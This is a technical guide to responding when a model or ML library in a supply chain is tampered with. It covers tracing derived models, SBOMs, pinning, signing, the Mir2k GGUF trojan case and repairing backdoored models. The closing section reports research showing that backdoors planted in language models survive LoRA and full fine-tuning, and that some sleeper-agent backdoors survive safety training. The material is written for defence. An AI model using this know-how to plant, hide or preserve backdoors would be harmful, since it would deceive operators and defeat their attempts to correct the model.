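A single sentiment classifier appeared in all four places. Its name was in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. One of the repositories, activepieces, used the model in a plugin and then published container images from the same code. Someone who installed one of those images would have had the classifier as a dependency without visiting its Hugging Face page.

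The classifier was flagged for its pickle-based file format, and only four of the 24 fine-tuned models used safetensors instead. People who adapt a model often keep its file format, so the table above allows for a code risk to pass through fine-tuning.

Only 43 of the 419 fine-tuned models were themselves flagged. Teams that checked the list for their own models, but not for the parents of those models, would have missed the other 376.

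These counts are probably too low, because the search relied on exact names and on parents that uploaders had declared. But the flagged model with the most references was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, and few of those references would have served real users. A team should therefore check what each path leads to before treating it as an emergency.

### Three verdicts, applied to the firm

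Each feature gets one of three verdicts.

- **Affected:** at least one path reaches the feature along edges that can carry this kind of tampering. Nobody needs to have seen any harm.
- **Not affected:** the team has a record of everything the feature depends on, and no path in it can carry the tampering.
- **Unknown:** the records are too thin for either verdict.

If a feature has no known path to the compromised component but its records are incomplete, its status is unknown. The team can't report it as unaffected, even when a customer is waiting for an answer, because a path may exist that was never recorded.

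The firm spends the morning of 13 March tracing which features are affected. By then, its engineer has found good evidence that only M's weights changed, so the firm follows the behaviour column of the table.

| Feature | Paths from M-Mar | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket summaries | Loaded by the summary service; also fine-tuned into A1, which the same service loads | Affected |
| Summaries on six customers' premises | Fine-tuned into A1, then M-Mar and A1 quantised together as Q | Affected |
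| Reply drafts | Loaded by the reply service | Affected |
| Ticket routing | Outputs used to train C, which the routing service loads | Affected |
| Search | Installed on the same hosts as E | Not affected, because this edge carries only code |
| Sales demonstration | Fetched to a laptop on 9 March and used with an adapter that nobody recorded | Unknown |

Nobody thought of ticket routing on the first day because its classifier, C, contains no part of M and has a different structure. C has kept sorting customers' tickets since then. But it was trained on labels that M-Mar produced, so if the tampering made M mislabel a certain kind of ticket, C may have learned to do the same. The firm switches routing off, and its customers' staff assign tickets by hand.

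Reply drafts are affected only because the reply service loads M-Mar together with the adapter A2. A2 isn't on the path, because the firm trained it on M-Feb and its weights are clean. Summaries have two paths, so replacing M-Mar would close one of them but leave A1 in place.

The firm listed search as "unknown" until the engineer had read M's files, and would change the verdict to "affected" if someone later found that M had run code. So it records the evidence next to each verdict.

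The firm found the laptop in its network's download logs. The person who built the demonstration is on leave, and nobody else knows which adapter it uses or whether that adapter came from M-Mar. The firm disconnects the laptop and keeps the verdict at unknown. Treating an unknown feature as affected causes almost no disruption when the feature is a sales demonstration. If customers need the feature, the team should name someone to find out whether it is affected and set a deadline.

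### Where to look when records are incomplete

Few teams will have the whole graph written down. They can usually recover much of it from files that other tools have left behind.

| Source | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files, which fix the exact version of each library | Which library versions a build should have had | Models and data that a program downloads when it starts |
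| Build logs | What a build actually downloaded, and when | Builds from before the oldest log |
| Internal model registry | Which models the team has released, and their stated parents | Experiments, and parents that somebody typed in wrongly |
| Download caches | Copies of the files themselves, often with a date or upload identifier | Anything deleted to free disk space |
| Container layers | The files that each step of a build added, including some deleted in a later step | Files fetched after the container started |
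| Training logs | The base model, datasets and start time of a run | Runs that someone started by hand |
| Laptops and notebooks | Work outside the official pipeline | Whatever their owners have forgotten |

Libraries are easier to trace than models or datasets. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, studied 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and could read the library dependencies from standard files. Only 2,008 of the applications listed the models they used, and only 308 directly named a dataset. For the rest, the researchers had to rely on descriptions that people had written. A team investigating its own products has better access, but it will probably also find good records for code and poor ones for data.

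Searching the source code for a model's name is a sensible first step, but it finds where someone typed the name, which may be far from the feature that uses the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that programmers often store the name in a variable, pass it between functions, or load the model only if some condition holds. The name can also be in a settings file or a database, where a code search won't find it. None of the usage patterns they extracted included a check of where a model had come from, so many teams will have no stored hash to compare.

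Model configuration files may also reveal a parent model that the documentation leaves out, because one field gives the name or path from which someone loaded a model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration of a chatbot called rockchatbot, in which this field still holds the name of a Microsoft model, DialoGPT-small. In other cases, the field may contain only a folder name.

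If the files don't show what a service loads, the team can run the service on an isolated machine and record what it loads. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs each library and model as a program loads it. This catches dependencies that exist only while the program is running. It won't catch a model that the service loads once a month, or only for one customer, unless the test triggers that load.

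The team doesn't know which laptops and notebooks to search, but network logs will show large downloads from model hubs. It is also worth asking everyone who trains models whether they used M after 3 March, and making clear that nobody will be in trouble for saying yes.

### When someone else made the derived model

So far the firm has searched forward from M through its own records. It may also use models published by others, any of which could be descended from M. To check those, it has to search backwards from each model to its parents, relying on what the publishers have recorded.

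On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's parent in an optional field called base_model, which nobody verifies. Horwitz and colleagues found in 2025 that fewer than 30 per cent of models named a parent. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25.8 per cent of all 2,751,212 model repositories had usable information about the parent in March 2026. True base models have no parent to name, but Lan and colleagues put them at only 0.4 per cent of all models, so they explain very little of the gap.

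Popular models are better documented, but 54.3 per cent of the most-downloaded fifth still lacked the information, as did more than 88 per cent of those in the bottom 40 per cent by downloads.

The problem gets worse over several generations. If someone fine-tuned M and someone else quantised the result, and each had an independent 25.8 per cent chance of naming the parent, the whole chain would be on record only about one time in 15. For models as well documented as the most popular fifth, it would be about one time in five.

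Some of the recorded lineage information is wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy it from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. Information is also missing. More than half of the 317,133 language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied had no label showing whether they came from fine-tuning, merging, quantisation or something else. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the missing labels from configuration files and tags, which raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. Because these labels are predictions, a team can use them to decide which models to check but shouldn't rely on them to clear a model.

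Another fallback is to look for the parent model in the text of a model's documentation page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models by simply listing every model that each page mentioned. The list included the correct parent for just over half of them. All these models had a known parent, so the method would presumably do worse on models with poorer documentation.

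A team can also compare the weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so they still resemble the parent's. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a few hundred megabytes of a model and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. This takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models with well-documented parents. It identified the right parent for all 13 that they scored and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

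This is useful when a publisher has said nothing, but it has limits that matter in an incident. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the two unscored models, had more layers than its parent, and the tool returned "no match" even though the parent was known. A negative result therefore can't show that a model is unaffected. The tool also can't detect training on another model's outputs, because the two models share no weights. It would find no link between C and M.

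If the base model was tampered with, the comparison could show that a model descends from M without showing whether it came from M-Feb or M-Mar. Bin Adil and Aamir report that some fine-tuned models match two versions of Mistral-7B so closely that the tool reports a tie. M-Feb and M-Mar may be even more alike if the attacker changed only a little. The firm would then have to ask the model's publisher when they downloaded M.

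### Whether absence from an SBOM clears a product

According to CISA's 2026 baseline, a good SBOM should let its recipient conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. A team could then clear most of its products with one automated search.

For software libraries this is a reasonable goal. The baseline calls for every component, including the dependencies of dependencies, and tools can read most of these from standard files. But Radanliev and colleagues cite research showing that different SBOM generators often give different results for the same software. For important products, the team can run a second generator and investigate any differences.

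The conclusion doesn't follow for models. The baseline doesn't require an SBOM to list non-code files, so a complete and correct SBOM might not mention M. If it does list a model, that model may be a descendant of M under another name, and the studies of Hugging Face suggest that the link to its parent will usually be missing.

An AIBOM should do better. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman tested how much an AIBOM would contain if a team generated it from public information. They took records of 2,942,466 Hugging Face models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and produced an AIBOM for each using a free generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

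The generator gives each AIBOM a score out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and awards points for each category in proportion to how many of its fields are present.

| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as format and serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
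| Basic details, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model documentation, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

These averages add up to about 57. The generator then takes off 10 or 20 per cent if critical fields are missing, and another 5 per cent if five or more important fields are missing. The final mean was 54.31, and no model scored higher than 68.70.

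The score probably overstates how useful these documents are for tracing lineage. Every AIBOM got the first 20 points, which are for fields that describe the document and contain little about the model. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything meaningful. Training datasets appeared in 39.35 per cent of AIBOMs. None of the fields in the published results gives a model's parent, so an AIBOM could score well and still not help find the descendants of M.

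The score may be too harsh in another respect. Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every AIBOM. Some publishers do document these, so the generator may be missing them, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules could have affected the results. The study also measures what one tool can collect from outside, and a publisher working from its internal training records could produce a much better AIBOM.

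A team can treat a component's absence from an SBOM as evidence that the product doesn't use it if the SBOM covers models and datasets as well as code, gives their hashes, and traces each model back to one that has no parent. The SBOM also has to describe what is actually running. CISA now asks SBOM authors to state whether they generated the document before, during or after the build. An SBOM made from source code before the build could easily miss a model that the product downloads when it starts.

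Gaps the author has marked are helpful. Under the baseline, authors should distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, and give recipients a way to ask about omitted security-related details. If a model's parent is marked as unknown, the verdict is unknown too, but if the supplier has withheld it, the team should ask the supplier for it.

### Models reached through an API

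Many products send requests through an API to a model that runs on a provider's computers. The customer never has the weights, so it can't compute a hash, read a configuration file or compare the model with its possible parents. For these features, the graph stops at the provider, and the verdict is unknown until the provider answers.

The customer's own logs should show which model name each request used and when, and sometimes a more exact version that the provider returned with the response. If the product uses a general name such as "latest", the model behind it may have changed during the exposure window without any change on the customer's side. The customer should also check whether it has trained anything on the provider's outputs, since the compromise could also reach its products that way.

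A request that merely asks "are you affected?" invites a one-word reply. More specific questions are harder to answer badly:

- Which versions of the model served our account between these dates and times?
- Does any of them descend from the compromised artifact through fine-tuning, merging, quantisation, training data or another model's outputs?
- Did any machine that handled our requests, files or keys load the artifact or install the compromised library?
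- If we fine-tuned a model on your service, which exact version of the base model did it start from?
- Did you establish this from training and deployment records, or have you found no sign of a problem so far?
- When will you next update us?

Providers may refuse to describe how they trained a model, for commercial reasons. They can still answer the second question with a yes or no, and say who checked and which records they used. A "no" based on complete training records supports a verdict of not affected. If the provider says only that it has no evidence of impact, the verdict should stay at unknown.

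A current SBOM from the provider may not show which features were affected either, because the provider may have replaced the affected model since the exposure window. The customer needs an SBOM from that window. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that sending an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer, and suggests that providers could supply SBOM snapshots through an API.

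## Pinning to a known-good version

Once a team knows which features are affected, it has to choose a version of the artifact that it can trust and make sure every machine uses exactly that version. The firm received the tampered weights because its code downloaded whatever was on the branch "main", so it has to change how its code refers to M as well as which copy it runs.

### References that can change and references that cannot

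A mutable reference can point to different files at different times. The label "latest" normally points to the newest release, and a branch moves with each upload. Anyone who controls the repository can usually move a tag such as "v1.2" too, even though publishers attach it to a single version. PyPI therefore advises maintainers to refer to commits instead of tags in their release pipelines.

An immutable reference is computed from the contents it identifies. A file's hash is the simplest example. A full commit identifier is a hash that covers everything in a repository at one moment and its history, and a container digest is a hash that covers every layer of an image. If someone changes the contents, the old reference no longer matches.

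To check LiteLLM's signed container images, users need the project's public key, which they can fetch by commit or by release tag. LiteLLM recommends the commit, because the tag relies on repository rules to stop people from moving it to a different commit. An attacker with enough access to the repository might be able to change those rules.

### A correct pin for each kind of artifact

The angle brackets below stand for full-length values.

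```
# Python package, in a requirements file
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:<64 characters>

# Hugging Face model
AutoModel.from_pretrained("publisher/M", revision="<40-character commit>")

# Hugging Face model that needs code from another repository
AutoModel.from_pretrained("publisher/M", revision="<commit of M>",
    trust_remote_code=True, code_revision="<commit of the code>")

# Container image
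ghcr.io/berriai/litellm@sha256:<64 characters>

# Dataset
load_dataset("publisher/tickets", revision="<40-character commit>")

# Hosted model
model="gpt-4o-2024-11-20"
```

Once one entry in a Python requirements file has a hash, pip won't install any package that lacks one, so the file has to list every dependency with its hash.

A Hugging Face model may need two pins. If its code is in the same repository as the weights, one revision covers both. If the configuration names code in a different repository, Transformers fetches the newest version of that code unless the team also sets the code revision. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found that developers often confuse pinning, which fixes the version of the code, with the switch that allows remote code to run, and believe that setting one takes care of the other.

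The team should also store its own hash of every model file, because pinning to a commit still relies on the hub to look up that commit and return the right files. After the July intrusion, customers who had stored hashes could check their models without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

A container digest fixes what is in the image but not what the program downloads after it starts. Similarly, some datasets contain only links to pictures or web pages, whose content can change while the links stay the same, so the team has to save and hash the content itself.

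Hosted models have the weakest pin, since the customer has no file to hash. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common programming mistakes, contrasts the dated name above with the alias "gpt-4o", which the provider can move to a newer model. Its predecessor, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), warns that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice, and recommends recording the exact identifier with every run. Even with an exact identifier, the customer has to trust the provider to run the model that was named. Sharif, in a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, finds no production system that signs outputs to tie them to a model version.

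A hash of a derived model doesn't identify its parent. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of methods for detecting risky requests inside language models, compared a model with a 4-bit build of it. The study had the hashes of the 4-bit files but couldn't confirm which revision of the weights they came from, so it couldn't attribute the differences to quantisation alone. When a team quantises a model, it should record the parent's full commit, because it may be impossible to work out later.

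### Lock files and the LiteLLM installs

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package that a product installs, including the dependencies of dependencies. Tools such as "uv lock", "pipenv" and "pip-compile" with its hash option can produce one. The command "pip freeze" also lists packages and versions, but PyPI stresses that its output is not a lock file because it has no hashes.

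A version list protects a team from new releases, and PyPI's rule against replacing files makes it safer than it would be elsewhere. However, an internal mirror or a second package index may hold different contents under the same name and version number, and the installer could not detect the difference.

Even a plain version list would have kept most builds away from the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, but many builds didn't have one. PyPI estimated how many by comparing downloads of those releases with the usual rate of installs. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 258,000 installs in the 152 minutes the malicious releases were available. The 119,000 recorded downloads of those releases are about 46 per cent of that total.

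PyPI gives the result as 40 to 50 per cent. The two ends of the weekly range would give 39 and 53 per cent. The estimate also rests on several assumptions:

- People installed LiteLLM at the average weekly rate during those two and a half hours. They fell on a Tuesday, around midday in Europe, when the real rate may have been higher. In that case the unpinned share was lower.
- Every download of a malicious version came from an install without a pin. Some may have come from researchers, mirrors, or tools that had automatically updated a pin.
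- Both figures count the same thing. Installs from a local cache never reach PyPI, so neither figure includes them.

The estimate is also of installs, not companies. Still, it would have to be very wrong for unpinned installs to be rare. LiteLLM's official container image, which used pinned dependencies, was unaffected in March.

### Choosing a version to trust

Going back to an earlier version makes sense if an attacker hijacked an honest publisher, since versions published before the hijacking may be good. LiteLLM's maintainers gave users unusually strong evidence that their earlier releases were good. They downloaded those releases from PyPI, computed their hashes, and searched them for known signs of the malware. They also compared the releases with the source code on GitHub, which was a useful reference because the attackers had not touched it. They then published the results, which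 covered version 1.82.6, the last release before the attack.

Model weights usually can't be checked by rebuilding them and comparing the files, because training rarely produces identical numbers twice. A team deciding whether to trust an older model has to rely on dates, stored hashes and signatures instead.

If the publisher was malicious from the start, no version is good, and the replacement has to come from a different publisher. There was no earlier good version of the fake Llama that JFrog found, or of the fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer reported, which copied the real model's documentation almost word for word. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German guide for people who run models locally, recommends starting from the link on the developer's official website instead of searching the hub by name. It adds that download counts and likes don't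 show that an account is trustworthy.

Poisoned training data makes every version trained on it suspect, even if the publisher is honest. Suppose someone poisoned a dataset in January, and a publisher trained version 2.0 on it in February. Version 2.0 is suspect even though its hash and signature are correct. Version 2.1 is also suspect if the publisher fine-tuned it from 2.0, even using only clean data. Version 1.9 may be good if the publisher trained it on a snapshot from the previous autumn. The team should therefore check which snapshot each training run used, since a model's release date doesn't show this. Any model the team has derived from a suspect version needs separate treatment.

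The team may not know at first whether a publisher is a victim or an attacker. A long release history and a working contact outside the hub suggest a victim. Until the team knows, it shouldn't go back to any of that publisher's versions.

### What the evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Upload date before the exposure window | The version predates the known tampering | The attacker may have arrived earlier, or altered the record |
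| Hash stored elsewhere before the window | The file hasn't changed since then | The file may already have been bad |
| Registry's signature | The file matches what someone uploaded | The uploader may have stolen the publisher's token |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the publisher's key or login signed these files | The key may be stolen, or the training data poisoned |
| Build attestation | A named workflow built the file from a named commit | The source code or the workflow may be compromised |
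| Publish attestation | An approved pipeline uploaded the file | The pipeline may be compromised |

An attestation is a signed statement about where an artifact came from. The last two rows follow *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), which compares what each registry signs. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) applies the point about stored hashes to lock files.

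Attestations can be useful even when an attacker obtains valid ones. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which publishes a popular computer-vision package. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations, as Nesbitt describes. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those had none. Investigators could therefore tell which route each release had taken. But a team that installed anything with a valid attestation would have installed the first batch.

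An outsider can also gain the ability to publish a package. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, publishers can authorise a GitHub repository to release their package. npm stored the repository's name rather than its permanent ID, so anyone who claimed an abandoned name could release the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GitHub has since shipped fixes.

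Signing is newer for models than for packages. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signer lists the model's files, such as weights, configuration and datasets, with a hash of each, and signs the list. To check a model, a team recomputes the hashes and tests the signature against the publisher's key or identity. The team has to decide in advance whose signature it expects, because an attacker can sign a file too.

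OpenSSF advises publishers to sign a model during training. Users should then check the signature before they deploy the model or build another from it. This check would have caught the replaced weights of M if M's publisher had signed the originals with a key that wasn't accessible from the hijacked account. It would have been less useful if the hub had created the signature. For example, OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data-science site, that signs models automatically during upload, so an intruder uploading from a hijacked account would presumably receive a valid signature.

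Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, but most teams will still encounter many unsigned models on Hugging Face. The signature format also leaves room for details such as a model's training data, but Maruseac and colleagues listed these as future work in 2025, so a valid signature isn't evidence of what a model was trained on.

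Publishers who don't want to look after a signing key can use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to a login, such as an email address, through a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that would have let someone with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers had released fixes on 22 November, the day they received the report. One of the fixes was to Sigstore's Python library, which the tool for signing models is built on, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. A team should update its checking tools before relying on their results.

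### The Mir2k models

Two models that the account Mir2k published on Hugging Face in November 2026 show how pinning to an earlier version can remove one part of an attack and leave another in place. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found them with the malspark project's scan of every public model repository. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup, and also looked for extra data at the end of model files. It did not test for backdoors in the weights.

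| Date | Event | What a version pinned at that point contains |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November | Mir2k uploads the first model with a hidden program and a clean template | The program, without the trigger |
| 24 November | Mir2k uploads the second model in the same way | The program, without the trigger |
| 26 November | Mir2k replaces both templates, twice | The program and the trigger |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings | The program and the trigger |
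| By 28 November | Hugging Face disables the repositories | Nothing new to download |

The hidden program was a Windows trojan that could steal passwords and watch the user's screen. It sat in a part of the GGUF file that model-running software ignores, so loading the model didn't start it. The new template made the model begin every reply with a command, and the trojan started only if the user copied and ran that command.

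A team that had pinned the file on 25 November would have avoided the command. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so changing the template changes the file's hash. But the pinned file would have contained the trojan from the start and would have passed every later hash check. Nothing in the file would have run the trojan, but the team would still have kept malware on its servers and perhaps sent it to customers.

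Düzgün points out that safetensors models usually keep the template in a separate file. A team that hashes only the weights would miss a change to that file, so the pin has to cover every file in the repository. The safetensors loader does reject files with surplus data at the end, so an attacker can't hide anything there.

Mir2k was a malicious publisher, so the team should replace the model with one from another publisher. Düzgün has released a free tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged. KIberblick, which had not tested the tool, advises reading its code first and running it in isolation, because it had been public only since 27 November. A rebuilt file would still contain weights from an account that had distributed malware.

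The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads that Düzgün counted across the five malicious models. KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. KIberblick also used a hash to confirm that a file on Ollama was one of the other malicious models, without downloading it.

### Waiting before adopting a new release

Many teams could avoid bad releases by waiting for other people to find the problems first. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", in which the installer ignores any package version uploaded within a set period, such as the last three days. The setting is `exclude-newer = "P3D"` in uv, a Python installer, and `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` in pip 26.1 or later.

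Waiting three days before installing a new release would have been more than enough to avoid the March attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx and LiteLLM's October release, since each malicious release was available for less than four hours.

A three-day wait would have been too short for the first Mir2k model. Mir2k uploaded it on 22 November, so the rule would have allowed it on the 25th, a day before the scan. The rule would at least have held back the new template until the 29th if the team had counted from each change rather than from when the repository first appeared.

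A three-day wait would also have protected the firm only briefly. It would have kept the firm on M's old weights on 5 March, but the tampered ones would have become eligible the next day, six days before the publisher's announcement. Researchers scan new package uploads for malware, so they often find it quickly. A change in a model's behaviour can go unnoticed for much longer, so a longer wait makes sense for models, though it still guarantees little.

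If everyone waited, a bad release would have fewer early users to notice it. This matters because users' reports sped up PyPI's response to the LiteLLM attack. But security researchers also scan new packages, and they can do this before anyone puts a release into production.

A more serious drawback is that a waiting period delays security fixes, so these are usually exempted. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, ignore the waiting period for security updates by default, and PyPI recommends combining the wait with a scanner that finds known vulnerabilities. An engineer can also override the wait for a single package. The exemption should depend on an independent advisory, because an attacker can easily describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

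### How pins fail

A team can pin the bad version by mistake. A lock file created during the LiteLLM attack could have recorded version 1.82.8 with its correct hash, and every later install would have passed the hash check. PyPI's removal of the release would not have stopped installs from a company's own mirror. During an incident, the team should search its lock files as well as its machines for the bad versions.

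A leftover file can also cause the wrong version to run unnoticed despite a pin. In *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), a study of forged watermarks in AI-generated images, the setup script installed the pinned libraries, left a marker file, and skipped installation whenever it found that marker. The marker survived between sessions but the installed libraries didn't, so later sessions ran with the wrong version of a library while the check still passed. The researchers fixed this by having the script check the installed versions. A response team can do the same for a model by hashing the file that the running service has loaded.

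Hugging Face's library chooses its cache folder for downloaded models when a program first imports the library, and it ignores later changes to that setting. A team that empties only the folder named in its settings could therefore leave a tampered model in the default folder.

A known-good version can become unavailable. A publisher may delete old releases or rewrite a repository's history, and a registry may block a whole package while it investigates one release. A pin is of little use if nobody can supply the file, so the team should keep its own copy of every artifact it depends on and store the hashes separately.

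Going back to an older version also brings back its flaws. Before pinning, the team should look up the older version in a vulnerability database and check what later releases fixed. If the team has to accept a known flaw, it can restrict access to the affected feature and set a date to review the pin. Without a review date, a temporary pin can easily stay in place for years and block later fixes.

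### Pinning M

On the afternoon of 13 March, the firm looks through M's history on the hub. The last upload before 3 March dates from 11 February. The intruder controlled the publisher's account and might also have altered older files, so the firm wants evidence from another source.

The firm finds that evidence in a backup. It trained the adapter A2 on 24 February and backed up the training machine the next day, to storage that nobody can overwrite. The backup includes the weights, configuration and template of M-Feb. An engineer computes their hashes, which all match those of the 11 February files on the hub. The publisher also confirms that its login records show no unfamiliar access before 2 March.

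This is good evidence that nobody tampered with M-Feb, though it depends partly on the publisher's login records being complete. The publisher made no legitimate changes to M between 11 February and 3 March, so the firm loses no fixes by going back to it.

The firm replaces "main" with the full commit identifier in every service that loads M. It copies the files to its own storage and adds a check that compares their hashes each time a service starts. It also removes M-Mar from its caches, except for the sealed copy it keeps as evidence.

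Reply drafting is now pinned to the base model and adapter it used in February, but it will stay off until the firm has tested them. The new pin does not fix A1, Q or C, which the firm made from the tampered copy.

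## Repairing, retraining or replacing the artifact

The firm has to decide which of the adapter A1, the quantised build Q and the ticket classifier C it can repair, which it must rebuild, and in what order to do the work.

### The options in order of cost

| Option | When it is enough | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | The publisher is honest and the version predates the tampering | Anything the team made from the bad version |
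| Rebuild a clean file around the same weights | The harmful part is separate from the weights, and the team has reason to trust the weights | Any tampering with the weights |
| Switch to another model or library | The team can't trust any version from this publisher | Anything the team derived from the old one |
| Retrain derived models from a clean base | The base was bad but the training data was good | Any fault in the training data |
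| Clean the data and retrain | The team can find every bad record, or has a snapshot from before the poisoning | Any bad record that the cleaning missed |
| Remove the behaviour from the existing weights | The team knows the trigger and can test the result | Any trigger that nobody knows about |

Restoring an earlier version is enough for most libraries, once the team has rebuilt the affected machines and replaced their credentials. The team should also retrain any model trained on those machines while the malware was there.

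Rebuilding a file makes the most sense when an honest publisher's weights match a stored hash and only the chat template has changed. It would be a poor choice for the Mir2k files, because their publisher was malicious.

Switching to another model means replacing whatever the team built to fit the old one. An adapter's weights fit one particular base model, so if the firm had switched from M to an unrelated model, it would have lost A2 as well as A1.

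Removing a behaviour from existing weights is the last option. Some methods need little computing time, but showing that the removal worked takes more effort and is very hard if nobody knows the trigger.

### Further training as a repair

A team with a backdoored model and plenty of clean data might try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning. Researchers test whether this works by planting a backdoor, fine-tuning the model on clean data and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that still produce the behavior the attacker wanted.

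In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (January 2026), Luong and Chen compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which trains only an adapter. They used LLaMA and two older language models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. They planted a backdoor in each model using either the BadNet attack, whose trigger was a rare string of characters, or the InSent attack, whose trigger was an ordinary sentence. Both backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time before any repair.

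The table gives the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning on each of three classification tasks. The first number in each cell is for full fine-tuning and the second is for LoRA.

| Model and trigger | Film reviews | Product reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare string | 77.6% / 99.7% | 43.2% / 92.6% | 99.6% / 100% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% / 100% | 27.7% / 84.2% | 100% / 100% |
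| RoBERTa, rare string | 13.8% / 99.7% | 46.1% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% / 87.1% | 20.3% / 98.8% | 98.3% / 99.8% |
| LLaMA, rare string | 33.7% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% / 100% | 90.2% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

LoRA fine-tuning left the backdoor working at least 84 per cent of the time in every test. Full fine-tuning did better on reviews, but the backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in eight of the 18 tests. Full fine-tuning is therefore not a dependable repair either, although people often call it the safer method.

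Many people assume that LoRA fails because its adapters are too small to hold the necessary changes. Luong and Chen argue that the adapter's effect is too weak and points in the wrong direction. With LoRA, the weights of a layer become

W′ = W + s·ΔW

where W is the original weights, including the backdoor, ΔW is what the adapter has learned, and s is a scaling factor. The strength of a set of weights is the most by which it can magnify an input (its largest singular value). For a simplified classifier with one layer, they prove that the correct answer beats the attacker's answer if

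s > (b / a) × (strength of W / strength of ΔW)

Here b measures how firmly the original weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's answer. The value a is how strongly the adapter favours the correct answer, minus how much the trigger can disturb it. If W is 40 times as strong as ΔW, b is 0.5 and a is 0.25, the scaling factor would have to be more than 80.

In the models measured, the adapters were far weaker than the original weights. The value of a also tends to be small, because the adapter has little to learn when the model can already do most of the task. For example, one backdoored BERT model scored 86 per cent on product reviews before any fine-tuning on them. When Luong and Chen increased the scaling factor on a trained LLaMA adapter, the attack worked almost every time up to a certain point, then failed abruptly. At a factor of 128, the model also became worse at its ordinary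 task.

The proposed remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly switches off a tenth of the original weights, so the adapter must learn more of the task. It also penalises the adapter for overlapping with the main directions of the original weights, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it scales the adapter up to match the strength of the layer being modified.

RoRA brought the success rate of the rare-string attack below 8 per cent in eight of nine tests, and to 30 per cent in the other. It added at most 17 per cent to the training time. The sentence trigger was harder to remove. On the grammar task, the trigger still worked 60 per cent of the time with BERT and 75 per cent with RoBERTa. Luong and Chen tested only moderately sized models and standard attacks, so it isn't clear how well RoRA would work against an attacker who had planned for it.

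Concern about persistent backdoors grew after *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some backdoors in that study survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor designed to survive later fine-tuning on tasks the attacker can't predict. Techniques that stop a model from forgetting old skills also helped to preserve this backdoor.

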